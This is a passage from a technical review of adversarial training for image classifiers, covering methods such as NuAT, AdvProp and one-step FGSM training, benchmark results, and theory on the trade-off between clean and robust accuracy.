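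NuAT, short for nuclear-norm adversarial training, looks at a whole batch of images together. Let D be a matrix with one row for each image and one column for each class, whose entries are the changes in the class scores caused by the perturbations. The nuclear norm of D is the sum of its singular values. Training on a batch takes three steps:

1. Add random noise of size α to every pixel, with a random sign.
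2. Take one signed step of size ε that raises the cross-entropy loss plus λ times the nuclear norm of D, then clip the perturbation to the budget. In every other batch, use the cross-entropy loss alone.
3. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss on the clean images plus λ times the nuclear norm for the perturbed ones.

Suppose two images both have score changes of (1, 0). The only non-zero singular value is √2, so the nuclear norm is about 1.41. If the changes are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), both singular values are 1 and the norm is 2, although the total squared change is the same. The penalty is therefore higher when the images' scores change in different directions. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that this smooths the network only where necessary, whereas a squared penalty limits all changes alike.

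### Harder datasets and the latest scores

NuAT ranked high on CIFAR-10 but not on the benchmark's other datasets. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and includes Pan's method of resetting the weights to their running average.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
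| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

Part of NuAT's failure is probably due to tuning. Pan's method also uses a nuclear-norm penalty, and with the penalty weight that worked on CIFAR-10, it reached only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 and 7.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. Cutting that weight to about a quarter or a third restored its robustness. The LIET paper also reports 19.55% for NuAT on Tiny-ImageNet, nearly twice the benchmark's figure, although NuAT still failed on CIFAR-100 there. A shared protocol removes many differences between methods, but it doesn't ensure that each method is well tuned.

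Pan's scores come from four runs on each CIFAR dataset and three on Tiny-ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 run took 1.05 hours, against 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for PGD. In the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet runs, robustness never fell far enough to trigger a reset, so the gains there came from the underlying method, which combines the nuclear-norm penalty with a penalty on each image's squared score change.

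The lead on CIFAR-100 also depended on a search over the weights of these two penalties. An early setting reached 26.10%, below LIET, and the final setting reached 27.15%. Pan reports the search results as AutoAttack accuracy, the same measure used in the final comparison. If those scores guided the choice of setting, the final figure is slightly inflated.

Chao Pan is the first author of the benchmark and of the LIET paper, and the sole author of the reset method. Pan took the baseline scores from the benchmark's released results instead of retraining the baselines. The public code makes these results easier to check, but an independent replication would be valuable because the leading methods differ by half a point.

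### A bound on the loss after the attack

You and Lee left the one-step attack alone and changed the loss that training minimises. Let z be the class scores for the clean image and z′ the scores for the perturbed one. Let p be the predicted probabilities for the clean image, and y a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The quadratic upper bound is

L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (p − y)ᵀ(z′ − z) + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂².

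The first two terms on the right are the Taylor approximation of the cross-entropy loss as a function of the scores. The last term bounds the error, because the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is at most ½ in every direction. Computing the bound requires both the clean and the perturbed scores, but no second differentiation.

In the two-pixel example, FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowers the score of class A from 0.6 to −0.3. If class B has a fixed score of 0, the three terms are 0.437, 0.319 and 0.203. Their sum is 0.96, while the true loss after the attack is 0.85. During training, the excess acts as an additional penalty on changes in the scores.

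You and Lee trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several attacks and measured accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Attack used in training | Ordinary loss | Quadratic bound |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 43.34% | 38.48% |
| N-FGSM | 45.17% | 47.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.41% | 48.35% |
| Ten-step PGD | 48.33% | 49.91% |

The bound helped N-FGSM and PGD by similar amounts, so it did not close the gap between them. It made almost no difference for FGSM-PGI, the strongest one-step method in the table. It also lowered clean accuracy in most cases. To limit this drop, You and Lee gradually switched from the bound back to the ordinary loss during training, which usually recovered some clean accuracy but lost part of the robustness gain.

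With random-start FGSM, the bound lowered robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy from 84.32% to 71.13%. You and Lee suggest that it smoothed the loss around misleading perturbations. This is possible because the inequality bounds the loss only at the perturbation the attack found, which doesn't guarantee a low loss at the worst point in the ball if the attack missed it.

### Larger budgets and wider networks

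The benchmark's ranking changes at larger budgets. The developers of LIET tested many of the same methods at 16/255, and also on a WideResNet-28-10, a much wider network than ResNet-18. Their AutoAttack results include several collapses:

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, wide network, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.97% | 22.50% | 27.17% |
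| GradAlign | 47.99% | 15.43% | 10.00% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.73% | 0.11% | 1.54% |
| NuAT | 50.04% | 0.13% | 12.84% |
| LIET | 50.01% | 25.22% | 27.33% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.26% | 25.09% | not tested |

FGSM-PGI and NuAT had almost the same accuracy as averaged PGD at 8/255 but lost nearly all their robustness at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-PGI had reached 26.76% with a ResNet-18, so the wider network alone was enough to make it fail. The wide-network results come from single runs, and developers may tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Even so, stability on a ResNet-18 at 8/255 is poor evidence that a method will remain stable in a larger model.

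Sriramanan and colleagues report this problem in their own method, NuAT, whose one-step version was less stable than a two-step version for large networks and long schedules. They therefore switch to two steps when the loss on clean training images suddenly drops, which they treat as a sign of instability. With weight averaging, this hybrid reached 54.96% on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-34-10 after 80 epochs, plus additional attack steps equivalent to 32 more epochs.

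Whether one-step NuAT outperforms PGD on this network again depends on averaging. NuAT reached 50.81% without averaging and 53.36% with it, while PGD reached 52.19%, apparently without averaging. An 11-step method that also perturbs the weights reached 56.17% but required much more computation.

One-step training has also worked on the full ImageNet dataset, though with a smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. A ResNet-50 trained with averaged NuAT classified 59.65% of clean images correctly, and 35.42% under a strong 100-step attack. Random-start FGSM reached 56.70% and 27.44%, respectively.

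### Fine-tuning networks that are already robust

FGSM is much more stable when training starts from a robust network. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) started with two image transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, that others had trained to be robust on ImageNet. They then fine-tuned the networks on smaller datasets with either plain FGSM or seven-step PGD.

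The experiments on Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, varied the budget and the share of Swin-B's weights that fine-tuning could change. Each accuracy is the highest the run reached under 10-step PGD at 8/255.

| Weights that fine-tuning changes | Largest budget at which FGSM stayed stable | Robust accuracy with FGSM | Robust accuracy with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8/255 | 50.13% | 50.24% |
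| Small added layers and the final layer | 12/255 | 56.86% | 57.78% |
| Bias terms and the final layer | 16/255 | 55.50% | 57.42% |
| Final layer only | 32/255 | 52.21% | 53.43% |

A ResNet-50 that Zhao and Bagchi trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 had almost no robustness to PGD. The two experiments used different architectures, but other researchers have reported the same collapse in transformers trained from scratch. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that limiting which weights can change stops the network from reaching the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described. When only the final layer changes, the network has few ways to distort the gradients that the attack relies on.

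FGSM is a weaker attack than PGD even when training does not collapse. When only the final layer was trained, with a perturbation budget of 32/255, the FGSM-trained network was about half as robust as the PGD-trained one. The two attacks' perturbations also became less similar as the budget grew, as expected from the Taylor error.

The difference between one-step and multi-step training was small at the usual perturbation budgets. Across five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning Swin-B, robust accuracy with FGSM was on average 0.39 points lower than with multi-step training at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. For ViT-B/16, the gap at 8/255 was 1.85 points. AutoAttack gave similar results on the two datasets where Zhao and Bagchi used it. Random starts and GradAlign did not improve average robustness on Caltech256, and GradAlign took 51% more time.

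Fine-tuning with FGSM took about a quarter as long as with PGD. This saving matters because updating fewer weights does little to shorten training with a multi-step attack, where each step still needs a pass through the whole network. On Caltech256, ordinary fine-tuning of Swin-B took 2.26 hours for all the weights and 0.71 hours for the final layer. With PGD, these times rose to 13.50 and 11.98 hours.

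Zhao and Bagchi also used FGSM in a two-stage procedure that trains the final layer first and then all the weights. On a dataset of dog breeds at 4/255, using FGSM in both stages gave 64.56% accuracy under 10-step PGD after 182 minutes of training, compared with 64.64% after 749 minutes when using PGD in both. These times exclude the adversarial training on ImageNet that made the starting network robust, so FGSM reduces the computation needed to adapt such a network but does not replace the more computationally intensive ImageNet training.

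## 2018 to 2026: what happens to accuracy on ordinary data

Researchers had reported small gains in clean accuracy on MNIST since 2014, but these gains did not carry over to photographs once PGD replaced FGSM in training. The clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Some researchers have since argued that such losses are unavoidable, while others have found settings in which adversarial training raises clean accuracy. The outcome depends on the perturbation budget, the number of training examples, the share of clean images in the training mix and how the network normalises its activations. It also depends on whether the test images resemble the training images, differ from them systematically, or belong to a new task.

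With unlimited data, a flexible model and perfect optimisation, ordinary training should already reach the lowest possible error on ordinary data, so adversarial training could at best match it. Any gain in accuracy on ordinary data therefore has to come from using limited data better or making optimisation easier.

### A problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust:

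- The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability.
- The feature x₁ equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03. The sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

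An attacker with a max-norm budget of ε = 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class. The average of these features then has mean −0.03y, and its sign matches y only 0.13% of the time. The attack is small compared with the noise in each weak feature and far too small to change the sign of x₁. A classifier that uses only x₁ is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

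No classifier can avoid this conflict. In 5% of clean inputs, x₁ points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these cases. The attack makes 95% of inputs look the same as these cases, but now x₁ is right and the weak features are wrong. The classifier follows x₁ in at most a fifth of them, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. In general, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to δp/(1 − p). More training data can't raise this limit, because it comes from the data distribution.

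For a linear classifier, adversarial training removes the weak features. A weight wᵢ on a weak feature adds ηwᵢ to the average margin, but the attacker can subtract ε|wᵢ|, which is larger. On MNIST fives and sevens with ε = 0.2, an adversarially trained linear classifier also gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold. The l_1 norm of its weights was 13.69, compared with 41.08 after ordinary training. The accuracies printed for this experiment can't all be right, because the adversarially trained classifier is reported to have scored higher on attacked test digits (74.65%) than on clean ones (70.05%).

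### Clean accuracy at different budgets

Tsipras and colleagues also trained convolutional networks against max-norm PGD. Some networks saw only adversarial examples, and others saw batches that were half clean.

| Data and budget | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, half-clean batches | Clean, adversarial only | Robust, half-clean batches | Robust, adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% | 95.29% | 95.05% |
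| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% | 89.51% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% | 69.10% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 88.27% | 86.54% | 55.60% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% | 37.56% | 41.93% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points at a perturbation bound of 2/255 and by 12.6 points at 8/255. Training on half-clean batches recovered 5.2 of those 12.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points. On MNIST at 0.3, mixing gave a much better tradeoff, raising clean accuracy by 1.8 points and lowering robust accuracy by 0.4. The best MNIST result at 0.1 was only 12 more digits classified correctly than with ordinary training, a difference that could be chance.

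"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" reports that adversarial training on small subsets of the data raised accuracy on unperturbed inputs, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as the training set grew and eventually became a loss. The paper attributes the early gain to data augmentation: with few examples, a network may not learn even the stable patterns well, and training on perturbed inputs helps it do so. With more examples, an ordinary network can also use weak patterns that an adversarially trained network cannot rely on.

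### Robustness needs more examples

Even when a robust and accurate classifier exists, learning it can require more data than learning one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) for two classes of normally distributed points in d dimensions, centred on θ and −θ, where θ has length √d and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4).

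A rough calculation gives the main result:

1. Take one labelled example and use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are θ plus noise.
2. On a new clean input, the margin is about d on average, with a standard deviation of about σ²√d. Both grow in proportion to d, so if σ is a small enough multiple of d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% accuracy.
3. An attacker lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. Noise makes up most of w, so this is about 0.8εσd, which cancels the margin unless ε is at most around 1/σ.
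4. Averaging yx over n examples divides the noise in w by √n. The attack becomes harmless once εσ/√n is small, so n has to grow as ε²σ², or ε²√d.

Doubling the perturbation budget ε quadruples the number of training examples n needed, and quadrupling the number of input dimensions d doubles it. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is nearly 50%, about the same as guessing.

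The proof depends on how well θ can be estimated from n examples. When n is small, every entry of the best estimate is within the perturbation budget. The attacker can therefore subtract the estimate from points in the positive class and add it to points in the negative class. Given the training data, the two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. The same perturbation defeats every learning algorithm, which is one possible reason adversarial examples transfer between networks.

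If every feature is exactly −1 or +1, however, rounding undoes any max-norm perturbation smaller than 1, and one example is again enough in a comparable problem. Linear classifiers can't round, so they still need many more examples. Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

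On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did. This agrees with the theory, but it concerns how quickly robustness improves with more data and doesn't by itself explain why adversarial training would reduce clean accuracy.

### How correct extra examples can mislead

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, showed how adversarial training can lower clean accuracy even when the best model is robust. In their problem, nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and the target is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, plus noise. The true function is therefore a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. An attacker may move a whole number slightly, which doesn't change its correct target.

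Ordinary training on 40 examples finds a straight line, which is almost right at every whole number. Adversarial training also has to fit the flat steps around the training points, so it finds a more complicated curve that does badly at whole numbers missing from the training set. With 25,000 examples, which include every whole number, adversarial training has the lower error. The loss is convex, so poor optimisation can't explain the result.

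If the true function is flat everywhere, the simplest fit is already robust, and adversarial training reduces error at every sample size by making the model less sensitive to noise in the targets. Whether adversarial training helps therefore depends on whether robustness requires a simpler or a more complicated function.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as they added training images. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, where extra data made adversarial training look worse. The groups also disagreed about MNIST with the full training set, where Raghunathan and colleagues found no loss and attributed the difference to a better initialisation. Training details like this can evidently change the sign of small effects.

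Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues studied linear regression without noise in a second paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020). When several weight vectors fit the data perfectly, the learner picks the shortest. Suppose the true weights are (4, 0, 1) and the first two inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances 1 and 10.

1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The shortest fit is (0, 0, 1), which misses the first weight by 4. Its expected squared error is 1 × 4² = 16.
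2. Add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 4. The shortest fit is now (2, 2, 1), which misses each of the first two weights by 2.
3. The expected squared error is 1 × 2² + 10 × 2² = 44.

The extra example is correct, but the fitted model uses the second input to account for half of the example's target. That input varies more in the test data, so the error in its weight increases test error more than the improvement in the first weight reduces it.

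Their general formula separates the two effects. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, v the part of the true weights that the extra data reveal, and u the part still unknown. The clean error falls by

vᵀΣv + 2uᵀΣv.

The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example they are 44 and −72, so clean error rises by 28. It can't rise if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, or if the data determine every weight.

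Both papers recommend robust self-training. An ordinarily trained model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and the robust model is trained both to match these labels and to fit perturbed examples. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression, this method gives the best possible robust error without raising clean error. On CIFAR-10, it had lower robust and clean error than plain adversarial training for every size of labelled training set they tried. This comparison doesn't establish a gain over ordinary training.

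### Are real images far enough apart?

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that real images do not impose this limit. They measured the smallest max-norm distance between images of different classes, with pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

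| Dataset | Closest test and training images | Closest pair within the training set | Twice the usual budget (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

All the distances between differently labelled images exceed 2ε, so no image can be within ε of two images with different labels. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset with a few broad classes), this required removing a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

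If all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input has perfect clean and robust accuracy. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so it can't bring another class closer than the correct one. Yang and colleagues also built neural networks with high clean and robust accuracy on some of the datasets, to show that networks can represent such classifiers.

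The measurements are weaker evidence than the theorem suggests, because high-dimensional data are far apart in the max norm almost automatically. A finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' problem would pass the same test, even though no accurate classifier for that problem is robust. With 10,000 weak features, two examples from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern the available images and don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution.

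Their diagnosis of current methods is more persuasive. Adversarial training and related methods left large gaps between training and test accuracy, so limited data or poor generalisation must account for some of the failure. Adding dropout to two of the methods narrowed these gaps and improved both clean and robust test accuracy compared with robust training without dropout.

### The budget at which the conflict begins

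For linear regression with unlimited data, theory gives an exact budget below which robustness costs nothing. Scetbon and Dohmatob considered normally distributed inputs with covariance Σ and true weights w₀. Against an l_2 attacker with budget r, the expected worst-case squared error of weights w, leaving out noise in the targets, is

‖w − w₀‖_Σ² + 2cr‖w − w₀‖_Σ‖w‖₂ + r²‖w‖₂²,

where c = √(2/π), or about 0.80, and ‖h‖_Σ = √(hᵀΣh). The first term is the clean error. Moving away from w₀ by a small h raises the second term by about 2cr‖h‖_Σ‖w₀‖₂ and lowers the third by at most 2r²|w₀ᵀh|. Comparing the two gives the condition under which the true weights are also the most robust:

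r ≤ c‖w₀‖₂/‖w₀‖_Σ⁻¹.

Here ‖w₀‖_Σ⁻¹ is the same norm with Σ⁻¹ in place of Σ. The limit is 0.80 for uncorrelated inputs with a standard deviation of 1. It drops to 0.11 for two inputs with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 and true weights of (1, 1). The conflict therefore begins early when the right answer depends on directions in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin blamed these same directions for tilted boundaries.

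The same calculation for a max-norm attacker, with uncorrelated inputs of standard deviation 1 and no true weight equal to zero, gives a limit of 0.80/√d, which is 0.014 for 3,072 inputs. This number doesn't apply directly to CIFAR-10, because image pixels are strongly correlated and classifiers are not linear regressions, but it shows how a max-norm budget that looks tiny can substantially reduce accuracy on ordinary data when there are many inputs.

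Above the limit, the most robust weights are no longer the true ones, and clean error rises. For l_2 attacks, the best robust solution is ridge regression, which shrinks the weights. Shrinkage often reduces error on new data when the examples are few and noisy, so it can help with a small dataset but hurt with a large one.

### AdvProp and separate normalisation

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, raised clean accuracy on ImageNet with full labels. Their method, AdvProp, trains on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images but normalises them separately. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each activation over a batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose an activation averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones. An equal mix has a mean of 1, which matches neither group, and the network stores statistics from these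 mixed batches for use at test time.

AdvProp keeps a second, auxiliary set of normalisation layers and shares all other weights. Each batch goes through three steps:

1. Attack the clean images, using the auxiliary layers to compute the gradients.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main layers and the loss on the adversarial images with the auxiliary layers.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights.

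The auxiliary layers are not needed after training. Xie and colleagues tested the method on EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks from the small B0 to the large B7, and on older ResNets. They used max-norm PGD with budgets of 1 to 4 pixel steps. The important control is adversarial training on the same mix of images with shared normalisation.

| Network | Ordinary training | Mixed training, shared normalisation, ε = 4 | AdvProp, ε = 4 | AdvProp, ε = 1 |
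|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3% | 76.2% | 77.1% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% | not tested |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% | not tested |

The ResNets gained accuracy with separate normalisation but lost it with shared normalisation. EfficientNet-B7 gained 0.6 points with shared normalisation and 0.7 with separate normalisation, a difference of 50 of the 50,000 validation images. Kurakin and colleagues had seen clean accuracy fall on ImageNet with perturbation budgets of up to 16 pixel steps. Xie and colleagues attribute their better result with shared normalisation to a smaller budget and a stronger network. A larger network alone isn't enough, since even ResNet-200 lost accuracy with shared normalisation.

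Small networks did best with weak attacks and large ones with strong attacks. At ε = 1 the attack takes a single step from a random start, so it is a form of FGSM. On B7 it gave 0.5 of the 0.7 points gained, and it needs three forward and backward passes per batch instead of the seven for the five-step attack. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) calls the extra computation a major drawback and changes the procedure to reduce it. Five-step AdvProp uses much more computation than ordinary training for the same number of epochs, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the training method only if extra computation would not have helped the ordinary network.

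It is also hard to tell how much the direction of the perturbation matters. Xie and colleagues tried several gradient attacks and got nearly identical results, but they did not compare them with random noise of the same size that had its own normalisation layers. This control would have been valuable because Miyato and colleagues' experiments on MNIST had shown that random perturbations can provide a large part of the regularising effect.

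Strong data augmentation reduces AdvProp's gain for large networks but doesn't remove it. AutoAugment automatically chooses combinations of operations such as rotation and shearing. B7 scored 84.0% with basic augmentation and gained 0.5 points from AutoAugment, 0.9 from AdvProp and 1.2 from both. B0 gained 0.5 points from AutoAugment but only 0.3 from the combination, with ε = 4.

### Shifted test images

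AdvProp helped much more on images that differ from the training data. Xie and colleagues used ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as blur and noise, ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs, and Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces local textures while keeping the shapes. For EfficientNet-B7, the results were as follows:

| Test | Ordinary training | Mixed training, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
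|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, corruption error (lower is better) | 59.4% | 56.0% | 52.9% |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 37.7% | 40.4% | 44.7% |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 21.8% | 25.1% | 26.6% |

The two adversarial methods had been almost equal for this network on ordinary ImageNet images, but here AdvProp is clearly ahead. This suggests that networks with similar clean test scores can still have learned different things. The non-robust patterns that help on ordinary test images may be less reliable after a shift, so a network that depends on them less would lose less accuracy. The gains also depended on network size, since B3 improved by only 0.1 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 7.0 for B7.

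### Language models and new tasks

Large pretrained language models can also benefit from adversarial training. FreeLB, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2019, perturbs word embeddings while fine-tuning a transformer. It takes several gradient steps on the perturbation, averages the weight gradients from all of them and then updates the weights once, whereas free adversarial training updates the weights after every step. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of the larger RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to 88.8. The lower scores came from ordinary fine-tuning of the same pretrained models, so pretraining can't account for the gains.

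The purpose is regularisation rather than defence, as in Miyato and colleagues' earlier work on text. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* also describes gains from adversarial examples in semi-supervised learning and in models that combine images with text.

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy on the original task but raise it on a new one. In 2020, Salman and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained with and without adversarial perturbations, then adapted both to other image-classification datasets. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate on the new datasets. The architectures and adaptation procedure were the same, so the difference comes from the perturbations used in the original training.

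Earlier findings by Tsipras and colleagues may help to explain this. The input gradients of their robust networks followed edges and other visible features of the image, whereas those of ordinary networks looked like noise. When they attacked robust networks with large perturbation budgets, the altered images began to look to people like another class. Visible features of this kind may be more useful for new tasks than weak patterns specific to one dataset.

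### Evidence from 2026

Current methods still show a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) is a recent attempt to reconcile the two. Pan and Yao found a pronounced trade-off on all three datasets in their benchmark. On CIFAR-100, for example, a one-step method called SSAT had one of the highest clean accuracies, 66.79%, but only 18.83% accuracy under AutoAttack.

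Such comparisons between methods overstate how much accuracy a network must lose to become robust. A network whose one-step training has partly failed also tends to have high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy, as Pan's measurements of the collapse showed. The benchmark also includes no ordinarily trained network, so it can't show whether any method improves on ordinary training.

It is less clear whether AdvProp's gains would persist in today's image models. The results above come from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet alone, whereas many newer models are transformers pretrained on far larger datasets, which leave less overfitting for a regulariser to correct. Most transformers also use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each input and so avoids the mixing of clean and adversarial statistics that AdvProp was designed to prevent. A fair test would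 compare adversarial perturbations with random ones in such a model, at equal computation, on ordinary and shifted images.
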